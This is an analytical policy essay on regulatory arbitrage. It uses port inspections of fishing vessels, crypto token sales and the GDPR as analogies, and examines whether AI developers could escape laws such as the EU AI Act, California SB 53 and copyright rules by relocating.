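Oil tankers are an extreme test of port controls because a government at war depends on them, and fishing is a more ordinary one. The Agreement on Port State Measures, a UN treaty in force since 2016, requires its members to name the ports that foreign fishing vessels may use, inspect vessels there and turn away illegal catches. It now covers more than 100 countries, including China and the whole EU.

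*Leveraging port state measures to combat illegal, unreported, and unregulated fishing* (Selig, Wabnitz and colleagues, 2025, *Science Advances*) used satellite tracking to study how high-seas fishing vessels responded to the treaty. It covered vessels of more than 300 gross tons in the five years before and after the treaty took effect, and estimated each vessel's catch from its engine power and hours spent fishing. *More scrutiny of domestic fishing fleets at ports*, a summary from the lead author's institution, the Stanford Center for Ocean Solutions, reports that the share of the estimated catch landed in member countries doubled between 2016 and 2021, and that the distance to the nearest port outside the treaty nearly doubled.

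Both figures would have risen even if no vessel had changed its route. When a country joins the treaty, the fish that vessels already land there start to count as landed in a member country, and the nearest non-member port may be farther away. The distance figure is still useful because it shows that avoiding the treaty now takes more fuel and time.

The researchers also found that owners can avoid the treaty's binding inspection rules, which apply only to foreign vessels, by registering a vessel in the country where it lands its fish. Visits to members' ports by vessels switching to a domestic flag rose by 30 percent after the treaty took effect. Some owners may have switched for other reasons, such as access to a country's fishing grounds. But domestic vessels made up 66 percent of port visits in the study in 2021, up from 45 percent in 2015, so the binding rules did not cover most visits.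 The treaty calls for members to control their own vessels just as effectively, but does not require the same inspections.

A shipowner can avoid port inspections by adopting the flag of the country that runs them, the reverse of using a flag of convenience. This works only if that country is more lenient with its own fleet. Foreign developers could similarly avoid an AI rule that applied only to them by operating through a local subsidiary, but this would not work against a rule that covered every product on the market.

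Other researchers have looked for diversion more directly. *IUU safe havens or PSMA ports* (Hosch, Miller and colleagues, 2023) used 2020 tracking data to score port states from 1 (low risk) to 5 based on the foreign fishing vessels that visited them. A country's score was higher if, for example, these vessels flew flags of convenience, came from countries with high corruption or were on lists of known illegal fishers.

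| Average risk score of visiting foreign vessels | 2017 | 2020 |
|---|---|---|
| Countries in the treaty | 2.45 | 2.46 |
| Countries outside it | 2.52 | 2.66 |
| Gap | 2.78% | 7.52% |

The gap widened almost entirely because scores rose outside the treaty, and Hosch and colleagues conclude that higher-risk fleets were diverting to non-members. An effective treaty would be expected to cause such diversion, but the evidence does not firmly establish that it happened. The pandemic closed some ports in 2020 and sent their traffic elsewhere. Treaty members also rose from 53 to 61 percent of port states. If the countries that joined had lower-risk visitors than those that stayed out, the average score outside the treaty would rise even if no vessel changed ports.

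By 2023 the risk had also fallen for non-members, though it remained higher than for members, according to The Pew Charitable Trusts' *Port State Measures Agreement Implementation Improves* (2026). Pew, which commissioned the port studies, suggests that the risk may have fallen because regional fisheries bodies adopted similar rules. The Pew Charitable Trusts' *1 international treaty has helped fight illegal fishing for a decade* (2026) counts 13 that have done so. The end of the pandemic's disruption could also explain part of the fall. High-risk vessels still tend to visit countries with weak rules or enforcement.

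None of these studies measures how much illegal fish reached the market, but an older case comes closer because it includes estimates of the illegal catch. *Casting light on the workings of illegal fishing markets* recounts that in the late 1990s, illegal fishing for toothfish in the Southern Ocean was so profitable that operators abandoned ships when caught and bought new ones. *Adapting to Regional Enforcement*, which covers 1995 to 2009, found that operators kept moving to new waters and changing flags. Yet the estimated illegal catch fell substantially. Much of the pressure came from patrols at sea, so the decline cannot be credited to port inspections alone, but the case shows that enforcement can reduce the total even when it drives some offenders elsewhere.

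### When port inspection works

Port inspection works best when a ship has few other ports to choose from. The fishing treaty has reduced the alternatives by adding members, but ships can still go to members that do not apply the rules. In 2020, fishing vessels from outside the EU made 275 visits to Dutch ports, 269 of them to ports designated for inspections. In neighboring Belgium, 2 of 147 such visits were to designated ports.

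Inspectors also need to share data, or they may miss a ship's record at other ports. The Paris MoU's inspectors have had a common database for years. The fishing treaty's information exchange started only in 2023, and Pew finds that members do not yet use it fully. False flags make the problem worse. Ship & Bunker warns that fuel suppliers can no longer rely on a ship's registration certificate when they check for sanctions.

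Finally, the seller has to need a regulated market for the cargo. In Global Fishing Watch's *Study finds global treaty curbing illegal fishing*, Jaeyoon Park, a co-author of the Selig study, points out that all fish caught by industrial vessels must pass through a port to be sold. Europe is the largest import market for seafood and received about half of all fishing vessel visits to foreign ports in 2020, which gives European inspectors a lot of leverage. They have much less over Russian crude, whose sellers need only a buyer willing to ignore the sanctions. An AI developer that depends on European customers is in roughly the same position as the fishing company, while one that works mainly for its own government is closer to the tanker operator.

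## What economic models and other digital markets predict

A strict AI law could drive developers to laxer countries, or it could shape the products they sell everywhere. Economists and lawyers have a standard account of how each would happen.

In a race to the bottom, governments cut their rules to attract companies, and each cut puts pressure on other governments to do the same. Liberia's ship registry put this pressure on Panama's in 1948. For a race to start, companies must be able to move cheaply, and the rules must cost them enough to outweigh other reasons for choosing a place, such as taxes and skilled staff. The government must also gain more from hosting a company than its own people lose from any harm, which is most likely when the harm happens abroad. For example, Liberia collected the fees for registering the *Amoco Cadiz*, whose oil spill polluted the coast of Brittany. Governments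 must also fail to agree on a minimum standard, since one would limit how far they could cut their rules.

The opposite prediction is the "Brussels effect", which the legal scholar Anu Bradford described in a 2012 article of that name. The EU sets strict rules for whatever companies sell in its market, and companies find it cheaper to sell the compliant version everywhere than to make two versions. Lancieri, Edelson and Bechtold give the example of Apple, which switched to USB-C chargers worldwide after the EU required them.

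*The Brussels Effect and Artificial Intelligence* (Siegmann and Anderljung, 2022) lists five conditions that make the effect more likely. The market must be large and served by multinational companies. Its rules must be stricter than those elsewhere in at least some respects. Its regulators must be able to write workable rules and punish violations. Buyers and sellers must not react so strongly to higher costs that the market shrinks. Keeping two versions of the product must cost more than selling one. Siegmann and Anderljung estimate that the EU makes up at least 15 percent of the world AI market, and other estimates go as high as about 22 percent.

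Rules spread abroad only if the companies they cover sell in many regions. EU chemical rules spread because chemical companies sell worldwide, but EU rules for the metal industry did not, because most metal companies sell within one region.

### Moving, leaving or complying

Whether a developer can escape a rule by moving depends on what triggers the rule. Origin-based rules apply to developers that work or have their legal seat in a jurisdiction, while market-based rules apply to developers that sell there. The figures below are invented and cover five years, in millions of euros, for two developers based in a country that has just passed an AI law.

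| | Large developer | Small developer |
|---|---|---|
| Cost of complying | 150 | 20 |
| Cost of moving abroad | 400 | 5 |
| Profit from customers in the country, before compliance costs | 1,000 | 15 |
| Choice under an origin-based rule | Stays and complies | Moves |
| Choice under a market-based rule | Complies | Gives up the market |

Under an origin-based rule, a developer moves if it would save more in compliance costs than it would spend on moving. The large developer would spend 400 to save 150, so it stays. The small one would spend 5 to save 20, so it moves, and it can keep selling to the same customers from abroad.

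Under a market-based rule, a developer saves nothing by moving, because the rule applies to its product wherever it is based. It can avoid the rule only by leaving the country's market, which makes sense only if compliance costs more than it earns there. The large developer would lose 1,000 to save 150, so it stays, while the small one would lose 15 to save 20, so it leaves.

The large developer would therefore accept a market-based rule costing up to 1,000, but would move to avoid an origin-based rule costing more than 400. A country with a valuable market can impose costlier rules if it regulates sales. A country with a small market may be better off regulating the developers it hosts, since a foreign company will not spend 150 on compliance to keep earning 100 there.

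The 400 in the table would pay for relocating researchers and replacing computing capacity. If the rule applied only to companies incorporated in the country, the large developer might avoid it for a few million in legal fees. A founder who has not hired anyone yet has almost nothing to move. Siegmann and Anderljung similarly expect extra costs to influence where companies build new factories more than whether they move existing ones. A country with an origin-based rule could therefore lose many future developers even if hardly any existing ones left.

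Actual compliance costs are uncertain, but early estimates for the EU's AI Act were modest. The European Commission put them at 6 to 10 percent of investment in developing a "high-risk" system, the Act's term for AI used in areas such as hiring and medical devices. A study for the Commission estimated up to 17 percent. Siegmann and Anderljung also cite venture capitalists who estimate the average AI company's profit margin at 50 to 60 percent. A product that sells for 100 and costs 50 to provide would still make about 41 if all its costs rose by 17 percent, so the increase would not be a reason to leave the European market. However, many AI companies lose money, and a company with few European customers has to recover the fixed part of its compliance costs from fewer sales.

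A developer that stays in the market must then decide whether to sell the compliant version elsewhere. Suppose this would cost it 5 in extra compliance work and 15 in lost sales, while maintaining a separate version for other countries would cost 30 (again invented figures). The developer would sell the compliant version everywhere, and the rule would spread without any other government adopting it.

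The cost of a second version depends on how early in development the two versions must differ. If a rule requires different training data, the developer may have to train a second model from scratch. If the rule requires only a notice telling users that they are talking to a machine, the developer can show the notice in Europe and leave it out elsewhere.

### What a market-based rule misses

A market-based rule gets its force from the threat of lost sales, so it does little against a developer that has none to lose.

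Some models never reach customers. A developer might use one only inside the company, to write software or run research, so banning its sale in Europe would cost the developer nothing. A large market could demand safeguards for such a model as a condition for selling the company's other products. Otherwise, regulating the model falls to the country where the developer works or keeps its computers, and the developer could move to avoid that country's rules.

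Publishing a model's weights for free creates a similar problem. The developer may earn nothing from downloads in a particular country, so losing access to that country costs it little, and people there can still download the file from a website abroad.

The harm may also occur in a country where the developer does not sell. Criminals could use a model sold only in Asia to break into a hospital's computers in Spain. Spain would be in much the same position as the countries whose coasts a shadow tanker passes on its way to India.

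### Companies that stay and ignore the rules

The table leaves out the option of continuing to sell while ignoring the law. Lancieri and colleagues include it in their model, a game in which governments and companies take turns. A government first decides whether to regulate, and companies then comply or evade. If they evade, the government can tolerate it or step up enforcement, for example by applying its law to conduct abroad. Companies can still withdraw after that. A country may end up with no AI rules, compliance, a mix of compliance and evasion, or companies leaving.

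A company will consider the enforcement stage before it decides whether to evade a rule. If the large developer in the table would pay 600 when caught, ignoring the rule is cheaper on average than spending 150 on compliance as long as the chance of getting caught is below 25 percent. A strict law with weak enforcement may therefore cause neither relocation nor withdrawal, because companies can simply ignore it.

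When many countries play this game at once, they also compete for investment. Lancieri and colleagues describe four possible results:

- separate national rules that companies can live with;
- harmonization by agreement;
- one powerful jurisdiction setting the standard for everyone;
- fragmentation so deep that companies must build separate products or abandon some markets.

*AI regulation* (2025) describes a basic trade-off between arbitrage and fragmentation. Tolerating evasion invites more of it, but a government that insists on its own rules regardless of the consequences may split the market.

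They expect countries to act independently in the areas they consider most important, such as computing infrastructure and training data, and to cooperate selectively on the rest. They consider a Brussels effect for AI unlikely in the short to medium term. They also warn that companies could drive a race to the bottom, in which rules converge on whatever the companies want.

The game's weakness is that it fits almost any outcome. As Lancieri and colleagues summarize it, it includes no estimates of what evasion, enforcement or withdrawal would cost, so it cannot show which of the four results is most likely. Their forecast may well be right, but it seems to come mainly from recent politics, such as President Trump's January 2025 order rescinding several AI safety measures, and could have been made without the game.

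### Is the threat of flight exaggerated?

In *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, law professor Abiri (2025) argues that good safety rules cost much less than companies claim and that the lead a country gains by dropping them does not last. Abiri therefore rejects the idea that a country must give up safety rules to win an AI race, which includes the fear that talent and capital will leave.

Abiri cites Bradford, who blames Europe's lag in technology mostly on shallow capital markets, harsh bankruptcy rules, restrictive immigration policy and rigid labor markets. Abiri also cites the British financial regulator's "sandbox", in which selected firms test new products under supervision. The sandbox cut the average time to authorization by 40 percent, and firms that completed testing attracted 6.6 times as much investment as peers outside it.

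Abiri cites Chatbot Arena, a site where users compare chatbots' answers, as evidence that leads in AI don't last long. The best American model's lead over the best Chinese one shrank from 9.3 percent in January 2024 to 1.7 percent in February 2025. Abiri argues that if every country drops its rules to gain such a brief advantage, none stays ahead for long and all are less safe.

The sandbox figures are weaker support than they look. The regulator chose the firms, and those that completed testing were probably the more promising ones, so investors might have preferred them anyway. The 40 percent saving is relative to the regulator's usual process, which suggests it was slowing firms down. Abiri accepts that badly designed rules do this, and cites the Dodd-Frank Act, the American banking law passed after the 2008 financial crisis, which added more than $50 billion a year to banks' costs.

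A survey by the App Association, a trade group, also suggests that European regulation slows companies somewhat. Jones (2025), in *Europe's AI rules slow tech startups while US speeds ahead, report finds*, reports that nearly 60 percent of the small European tech companies surveyed said regulation had delayed their products, compared with 44 percent of small American ones. The trade group has an interest in showing that regulation causes delays, and the high American figure suggests that many companies complain about regulation wherever they are.

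Even if Abiri is right about the harms, each country can have good reason to join a race that leaves all of them worse off. A government that attracts an AI company gets its jobs and taxes even if the company's best model is only a month ahead of its rivals. Abiri's argument applies best to governments that deregulate for national security, and much less to a small country that wants the revenue and expects the harm to fall elsewhere.

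### The Brussels effect, four years after the forecast

Siegmann and Anderljung made their forecasts in August 2022, when the AI Act was still a proposal. They expected companies to apply its requirements outside Europe for some high-risk products, and probably for some of the general-purpose models that other products run on. They expected little effect from the Act's bans and only a weak effect from its disclosure rules. They also thought other governments would copy parts of the Act. In Brookings' *The EU AI Act will have global impact*, published two months earlier, Alex Engler had predicted only a limited Brussels effect.

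So far, governments have copied the EU's AI Act less than Siegmann and Anderljung expected. CEPA's *Burying the Brussels Effect*, a survey of national laws by a Washington policy institute, found that Peru had two laws along European lines, while similar bills in Canada and Brazil had stalled in the legislature. Norway was adopting the Act itself, but Switzerland had declined to. South Korea borrowed the language of risk and transparency but did not require outside audits, and its fines are capped at about €21,000, compared with up to 7 percent of worldwide turnover in the EU.

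Siegmann and Anderljung correctly predicted that the United States would not adopt stricter AI rules than the EU, but they did not foresee that it would press its allies to deregulate, as Abiri describes.

The evidence on companies is harder to interpret. Hajdari (2026), in *How the EU AI Act is reshaping company rules*, reports on a Thomson Reuters Foundation study of 2,973 companies. Only 13 percent had a formal AI governance framework, and 53 percent of those cited the Act. Of the companies that cited it, 47 percent had their headquarters outside the EU. That is about 96 companies, or 3 percent of the sample, which is weaker evidence of a Brussels effect than the 47 percent figure suggests on its own.

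Many of these companies probably have a legal obligation to follow the Act, because it also covers foreign companies whose AI systems people use in the EU. Hajdari says at the start of the article that they have no such obligation. Greenleaf's *EU AI Act* separates standards that foreign companies adopt because EU law requires it from those they adopt for other reasons. A company in Texas that cites the Act may be obeying it only for its European customers. Its compliance would count as a Brussels effect in Siegmann and Anderljung's sense only if it also followed the Act's rules in Texas, and one cannot tell from citation counts whether it does.

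Other signs are weak. According to *A Longitudinal Measurement of Privacy Policy Evolution for Large Language Models* (2025), Mistral, a French company, was the only chatbot provider to mention the AI Act in its privacy documents, though providers still used terms from the EU's older data protection law. Privacy documents are an unlikely place to find evidence of compliance with an AI law, so this does not prove much. The Brussels Times' *Is the EU AI Act reviving the Brussels Effect?* reports that some American companies responded to earlier EU digital laws by changing only their European services.

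It is too early to judge the effect on high-risk products, where Siegmann and Anderljung expected it to be clearest. The rules for these products were not due to apply until August 2026, and Funcas' *EU Dependence on U.S. Technology* (2026) warned in January that a proposed delay would weaken the EU's influence on other countries' rules.

### Token sales after July 2017

Crypto fundraising offers a more direct test of whether companies move when a government gets stricter. In an initial coin offering, or ICO, a start-up raises money by selling new digital tokens to investors around the world. In July 2017 the US Securities and Exchange Commission concluded in a report that one project's tokens were securities, which meant that American securities law could apply to many other offerings. Europe had no comparable crackdown that summer.

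Sharma, Bhatt and Giri (2026), in *Regulatory Migration to Europe*, counted initial coin offerings (ICOs) in eight world regions for each month from 2014 to 2021. They compared the change in Europe after July 2017 with the change elsewhere, controlling for worldwide monthly changes in the number of ICOs. Europe gained 13.9 ICOs a month relative to the other regions, from a starting point of 2.6.

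Most of that gain comes from comparing absolute increases. Europe rose from 2.6 offerings a month to 18.7, while the average of the other seven regions rose from 0.5 to 2.7, and the difference between the two increases is 13.9. Europe already had 43 percent of the world's offerings before the report, so a worldwide boom would have added far more offerings there than in an average region even if nobody had moved.

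Europe's share after July 2017 was 50 percent. If it had stayed at 43 percent, Europe would have had about 870 offerings in that period instead of 1,008, or 2.6 fewer a month. That difference of 2.6 is a better estimate of the shift than 13.9. It is still a real increase, and Sharma and colleagues report that the effect remained statistically significant in models better suited to proportional growth.

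It is less clear that the extra offerings came from America. Sharma and colleagues ran the same test on North America and found a small relative increase of 1.3 offerings a month, whereas an exodus should have produced a fall. The boom would have inflated this figure too, so it could have hidden some departures. Sharma and colleagues do not claim to have shown that the American report caused the shift, but they cite earlier work by Bellavitis, Cumming and Vanacker, who found that restrictions in one country tended to coincide with a short-run rise in offerings elsewhere.

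Where they could, Sharma and colleagues assigned each project to the country where its legal entity was registered. Some of the movement may therefore have been only on paper, with the founders still working in California. Europe's gain falls from 13.9 to 5.7 if the count leaves out six crypto hubs, including Switzerland, Malta and Gibraltar. These hubs had tried to attract such business, as open ship registries do.

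A token sale needs a legal entity, a website and some lawyers, so moving one costs about as little as moving the small developer in the table. The study is therefore a reasonable guide to how AI companies might choose where to incorporate, but it gives little reason to expect a company with hundreds of researchers and its own data centers to move them over a rule of similar cost. Even token sellers could not fully escape American law by moving, because it could still apply if they sold to American investors. Some excluded Americans from their sales, giving up that market.

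### Lessons from data protection

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) took effect in May 2018. It covers companies anywhere in the world that offer goods or services to people in the EU or monitor their behavior, so a company that wants European users cannot avoid the law by moving abroad. The calculation above predicts that large companies would comply and that some small ones would stay out of Europe or never start.

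Large companies did spend money on complying with the GDPR. Siegmann and Anderljung cite a PwC estimate that 68 percent of American companies would spend between $1 million and $10 million. They also cite a Princeton thesis that found 58 percent of popular websites gave American users two of the GDPR's main rights, to have their data deleted and to take it elsewhere. The thesis is better evidence of a Brussels effect than anything yet available for the AI Act, because it concerns what companies offered outside Europe. Even so, 42 percent of the sites did not offer both rights, and some of those that did may have been responding to similar rules that California was adopting.

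The effect on start-ups is less clear. Nicholas Martin and colleagues interviewed German start-ups that depend on personal data and could not establish whether the GDPR had helped or hurt innovation. Such interviews miss founders who gave up or never began. Michal Gal and Oshrit Aviv argue that the law favored large companies by making it harder for new ones to enter, as the table would predict. Barriers to entry are a different problem from companies moving abroad, and applying a rule where a product is sold instead of where it originates does not remove them.

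The GDPR also left companies some choice over who would enforce it. Ireland's data protection authority took on much of the responsibility for supervising Google and Facebook because both have their European headquarters there. In 2021 the Irish Council for Civil Liberties reported that 98 percent of the major cases referred to Ireland remained unresolved. Lancieri and colleagues consider the Irish regulator captured by the companies it supervises. A shortage of staff and money could also explain part of the backlog, though the authority's budget grew from €9 million in 2016 to €23 million by 2022. Either way, a company that could not escape the GDPR by leaving Europe could still affect how strictly it was enforced by choosing where in Europe to put its headquarters.

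## Which AI rules a developer can leave behind by moving

An origin-based AI rule may depend on where the company is established or where it trained the model. A market-based rule may depend on where the company sells the product or where people use the output.

Most AI laws passed so far apply based on where a system is sold or used. The table sorts the main duties, and its last column covers the case where a developer moves abroad but keeps all its customers.

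| Duty | Trigger | Does moving end it? |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act: duties for general-purpose models | Offering the model in the EU | No |
| EU AI Act: duties for high-risk systems | Selling the system in the EU, or use of its output there | No |
| EU AI Act: duties of businesses that use AI | Being established in the EU, or use of the output there | Only if nobody uses the output in the EU |
| California SB 53: safety plans and incident reports | Training a very large model, with no place stated | Probably not |
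| California SB 53: whistleblower protection | Employing staff, in practice in California | Probably, for staff who leave |
| New York RAISE Act | Developing, deploying or operating a model in New York | No |
| South Korea AI Basic Act | Effects on the Korean market or users | No |
| China's generative AI rules | Serving the public in mainland China | No |
| Copyright: copying works for training | Making the copies in that country | Yes, for future copying |

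### The EU's AI Act

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) amended the AI Act in July 2026. It changed parts of Article 2, which sets the Act's scope, but not the article's first paragraph, which lists who must comply. The law firm Osborne Clarke's marked-up copy, *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), shows the resulting text.

The Act covers any "provider" that puts an AI system or a general-purpose model on the EU market, wherever it is based. A provider is a company that develops AI, or has it developed, and offers it under its own name. The Act's definition of supply includes products that a business gives away, so a provider cannot avoid the Act by charging nothing.

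The Act can apply even when an AI system hasn't been sold in Europe. It covers providers and users of AI systems in other countries if the output is used in the EU. For example, a bank in Frankfurt might send job applications to a contractor in Manila, which ranks the candidates with AI software. The bank uses the ranking in Germany, so the Act applies to the contractor and to the company that made the software.

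That company may not know that its software is ranking candidates for a German bank. Recital 22, one of the explanatory notes at the front of the Act, refers to output *intended* for use in the EU, which would give the company a defense. But the article itself does not require intent, and recitals are not binding, though they help courts interpret the law.

The output rule covers AI systems, meaning finished products such as the ranking software, but not the general-purpose models they are built on. A developer that does not offer its model in the EU does not take on a model provider's duties when someone in Berlin reads text the model generated.

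Being based in Europe adds little to a developer's duties. The Act exempts research, testing and development before a product goes on the market, apart from tests in real-world conditions. A laboratory in Paris that sold its models only in Japan would have almost no duties as a provider, so it would gain almost nothing under the Act by leaving France.

Location matters more for businesses that use AI, which the Act calls deployers. The Act covers deployers established in the EU even if the people affected live elsewhere, so a carmaker in Munich that uses AI to screen applicants for a factory in Vietnam has to comply. It could probably avoid this by leaving the screening to a Vietnamese subsidiary, as long as nobody in Europe used the results.

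Under Article 54, a foreign developer must appoint an authorized representative in the EU before it offers a general-purpose model there, though some open-weight models are exempt. The representative checks that the developer has prepared the required documents, keeps copies for ten years and answers questions from the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises these models. If the representative believes that the developer is breaking the rules, it must resign and tell the AI Office why.

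A representative gives the AI Office someone within reach, but may have little to seize beyond an office and a set of files. A port authority that detains a ship, by contrast, holds an asset worth millions. *Global AI Governance*, by Hacker, Krishnan and Mauer, distinguishes a country's right to make rules for foreign developers from its ability to enforce them. Small countries in particular often cannot reach the people responsible or their assets. The paper suggests that such countries enforce their rules against local businesses that use the models, since those businesses cannot easily leave.

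The 2026 amendments postponed many of the duties but did not change who must meet them. According to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*, most of the high-risk rules will apply to stand-alone systems, such as hiring software, from 2 December 2027, and to AI built into products, such as medical devices, from 2 August 2028. The duties of general-purpose model providers have applied since August 2025.

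A developer can postpone the high-risk rules further by launching early. If it lawfully sells one unit of a system before the deadline, it can keep selling the same type afterwards without meeting the new requirements, until it significantly changes the design. Moving abroad would not give it this exemption. The exemption may not last long, though, because developers tend to update AI products often.

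### Choosing a regulator inside the EU

Under the GDPR, Google and Facebook could influence who supervised them by putting their European headquarters in Ireland. The AI Act largely prevents this for the biggest developers. The Commission alone supervises general-purpose models, so a developer has the same regulator in Dublin as in Paris.

The 2026 amendments extended this central supervision to most AI systems that a company builds on its own general-purpose model, and to AI inside very large online platforms and search engines. National authorities can ask the AI Office to act on a system under its supervision, and the Office has four months to tell them whether it will.

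National authorities still supervise most other AI systems, and they run sandboxes for AI products, similar to the British one for financial firms. Every member state must take part in at least one. Ahern (2025), in *Operationalising AI Regulatory Sandboxes under the EU AI Act*, warns that national authorities may interpret the Act differently in their sandboxes and that developers could "play sandbox arbitrage" by picking the most convenient one. Governments have a reason to make their sandboxes attractive because they hope to draw AI businesses to their countries.

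A developer might not have to move to use another country's regulatory sandbox. Draft EU rules posted on the Italian policy site Astrid would open the sandboxes to any provider that is covered by the AI Act and meets the conditions, so a start-up in Athens could perhaps apply in Madrid.

The main benefit would be protection from fines. *Article 57*, the sandbox provision as reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, bars authorities from fining a participant for breaking the Act if the participant follows the agreed plan and the authority's guidance in good faith. A developer whose product might not comply would therefore want the authority that reads the law most generously.

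But a sandbox offers less than a flag of convenience. Ahern points out that it cannot relax the legal rules, and that completing it does not create a presumption that the product complies with the Act. Participants also remain liable for damage they cause to others. Ahern thinks developers may find sandboxes unattractive for such reasons and may prefer to follow the EU's technical standards directly.

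Ahern's survey of national preparations dates from June 2025, when many countries were still designing their sandboxes, so Ahern is predicting sandbox arbitrage, not reporting it. The EU has since taken up some of these concerns. The amendments gave countries an extra year, until August 2027, to open their sandboxes, allowed the AI Office to run one for the whole EU, and required the Commission to adopt common rules on how authorities govern the sandboxes.

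Some high-risk systems, including certain biometric ones, need an assessment by an outside organization called a notified body. The developer can generally choose one from any member state, much as shipowners choose the classification society that surveys their ships. In both cases the company being assessed pays the assessor, which gives lenient assessors a commercial advantage. The effect should be smaller in AI, because developers of most stand-alone high-risk systems assess their own products.

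### American states, South Korea and China

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, applies to "frontier developers", companies that train a model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Those with annual revenue above $500 million must publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks. All frontier developers must report serious safety incidents to the state.

The definition of a frontier developer does not refer to California. A company that moved from San Francisco to Texas would still meet it, and California would probably still apply the law as long as the company did business in California. The courts would have to decide how far the law reaches beyond the state.

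American constitutional law can permit such rules. In 2023 the Supreme Court rejected a challenge to California's ban on selling pork from pigs whose mothers were kept in very small pens, although almost all the farms affected were in other states. Much like the AI Act, the ban sets a condition for selling in a market, so farmers could not avoid it by raising their pigs in Iowa. SB 53 is a less clear case, because its duties apply to developers and are not written as conditions for selling in California.

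SB 53 also protects employees who report serious dangers. This protection is closer to an origin-based rule, because California's employment law mainly protects people who work in California. A safety researcher who moved to Singapore with the company would probably lose it, even if the company continued to serve its Californian customers as before.

New York's RAISE Act, due to take effect in January 2027, places similar duties on frontier developers. The version the legislature passed in June 2025 covers models developed, deployed or operating at least partly in New York. Most of the leading American developers have their headquarters in California, so a law limited to New York companies would not have covered them.

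Developers could also ask the federal government to override these state laws. In December 2025, President Trump signed an executive order directing the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court. The order cannot override a state law by itself, which would take an act of Congress or a court ruling. But a federal override would let developers escape the state rules without moving, so lobbying for one may serve them better than relocating.

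South Korea's AI Basic Act, in force since January 2026, covers conduct abroad that affects the Korean market or Korean users. Foreign companies that exceed certain size thresholds and have no office in South Korea must appoint a local representative. The Völkerrechtsblog essay *When AI Rules Diverge* (2026) outlines the main duties, which include labeling AI-generated content and managing the risks of "high-impact" systems. The law leaves much of the detail to secondary rules and guidelines, so its text alone does not show how demanding it will be.

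China's 2023 rules for generative AI apply to services offered to the public in mainland China. If a foreign service breaks them, the authorities can have it blocked. The rules exempt companies that develop AI without offering it to the Chinese public, so a developer in Shenzhen that serves only foreign customers does not have to leave China to avoid them. It may still have to follow other Chinese laws, such as those on data.

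The Völkerrechtsblog essay argues that differences between national rules let companies work from permissive countries and reach stricter markets through intermediaries. The text of the AI Act leaves little room for this, because it covers importers and distributors as well as developers, and its output rule can apply even when the intermediary is outside Europe. Intermediaries could still make violations harder to discover, but that is more a problem with enforcing the Act than with its scope.

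### Where the copying happens

Copyright is the clearest case in which moving helps. Each country's copyright law generally covers only copying within its borders. Training a model usually involves copying the works in the training data, so the legal risk depends on where the developer copies them.

The leading example is the English High Court's *Getty Images (US) Inc & Ors v Stability AI Limited* (2025). Getty, which licenses photographs, alleged that the London company Stability AI had trained the image generator Stable Diffusion on millions of Getty's pictures without permission. According to Hogan Lovells' *Getty Images (US) Inc v. Stability AI Ltd (High Court)*, by the trial Getty accepted that there was no evidence of training in the UK, and it abandoned the training claim.

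Stability was legally based in Britain, but British copyright law did not cover the training because only the place of copying mattered. Nothing in the case suggests that Stability trained abroad to avoid the law, and developers have other reasons to rent computers in other countries. Getty is also suing in the United States, where it alleges that the training took place, according to Mills & Reeve's *Getty Images v Stability AI arguments on infringement of copyright* (2025). Training abroad therefore exposed Stability to another country's law but did not free it from copyright altogether.

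Getty still had an argument about imports. Under British law, importing an "infringing copy" is unlawful if the importer knows, or has reason to believe, that it is one. A copy made abroad, such as a pirated DVD, can count if making it in Britain would have infringed copyright. Getty argued that the trained model should also count as an infringing copy.

The judge, Joanna Smith, agreed that an "article" in copyright law can be intangible, so a file of model weights could qualify (Wilkins, 2025, *High Court decision on the Getty Images (US) Inc. and Others*). But she held that an infringing copy has to be a copy. Stability had trained the model on Getty's pictures, which changed its weights, but the weights did not store or reproduce the pictures. The model was therefore not an infringing copy, and importing it was lawful.

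Smith allowed Getty to appeal because the question was "both novel and important", as CMS's *Getty Images v Stability AI* reports. Getty took the case to the Court of Appeal in 2026, according to Pinsent Masons' *Why Getty's appeal won't address all UK AI copyright questions*.

A win for Getty on this point would make it much harder to escape British copyright law by training elsewhere. Bringing the finished model into Britain could then infringe copyright, so the rule would work like a market-access condition. The rule might still not cover models that stay on American servers while British customers use them over the internet, because the customers receive only the output.

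Other courts may also reach a different conclusion about what a model contains. A week after the Getty judgment, a court in Munich found that OpenAI's models did contain copies of German song lyrics, which ChatGPT could reproduce in response to simple prompts. The two rulings concerned different models and different evidence, so they conflict less than they appear to. If a model has memorized a work closely enough to reproduce it, moving the model also moves the copy.

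A claim about a model's output does not depend on where the developer trained the model. Sidley Austin (2025) concluded from the Getty judgment that companies training models outside the UK "face little legal threat inside it", which is roughly right for training but too broad for output. Getty won a small part of its case because some images made by early versions of Stable Diffusion carried Getty's watermark, which infringed its trademarks. Law360's *AI Developers Get Warning Shot With EU Google Opinion* reports that an adviser to the EU's highest court has suggested that Google could be liable for Gemini responses that infringe copyright, though the court does not have to follow this advice.

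### Japan, Singapore and Recital 106

If the place of copying decides which law applies, a developer can copy works in a country that allows it. Japan has permitted copying for data analysis since 2019, including by commercial companies. Its exception does not cover copying meant to let people enjoy the work itself, or copying that would unreasonably harm the copyright owner. Singapore has had a similar exception since 2021, and contracts cannot override it. But Singapore requires the developer to have lawful access to the works, so the developer could not knowingly copy its training data from a pirate library.

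Britain's copyright exception for data analysis covers only non-commercial research. The EU allows commercial developers to copy works they can lawfully access, unless the owner has reserved the right, for example through a machine-readable notice on a website. American developers rely on fair use, which courts judge case by case. Fair use does not protect every developer. TechSpot's *A court just ruled that training an AI on someone else's editorial* (2026) reports on a ruling against Ross, a company that made an AI legal research tool.

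The sums at stake can be large. In 2025 Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle a lawsuit by authors whose books it had downloaded from pirate libraries. (Training in Singapore would not obviously have helped, because of the requirement of lawful access.)

A developer can use these exceptions without moving its headquarters, for example by renting computers in Tokyo and keeping its researchers in London. This makes the training run easier to relocate than anything else except the legal seat. But the developer has to move all the copying, including the collection and preparation of the data. An engineer who downloads part of the data to a laptop in London has made a copy in Britain.

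The EU anticipated this kind of arbitrage. Article 53 of the AI Act requires providers of general-purpose models to have a policy for complying with EU copyright law, including copyright owners' reservations of their rights. According to Recital 106, this duty applies to any provider that offers a model in the EU, wherever it was trained, so that no provider gains an advantage in the European market by using lower copyright standards elsewhere. Under this approach, a developer that trained a model in Tokyo would still have to respect a reservation on a French newspaper's website to sell the model in France.

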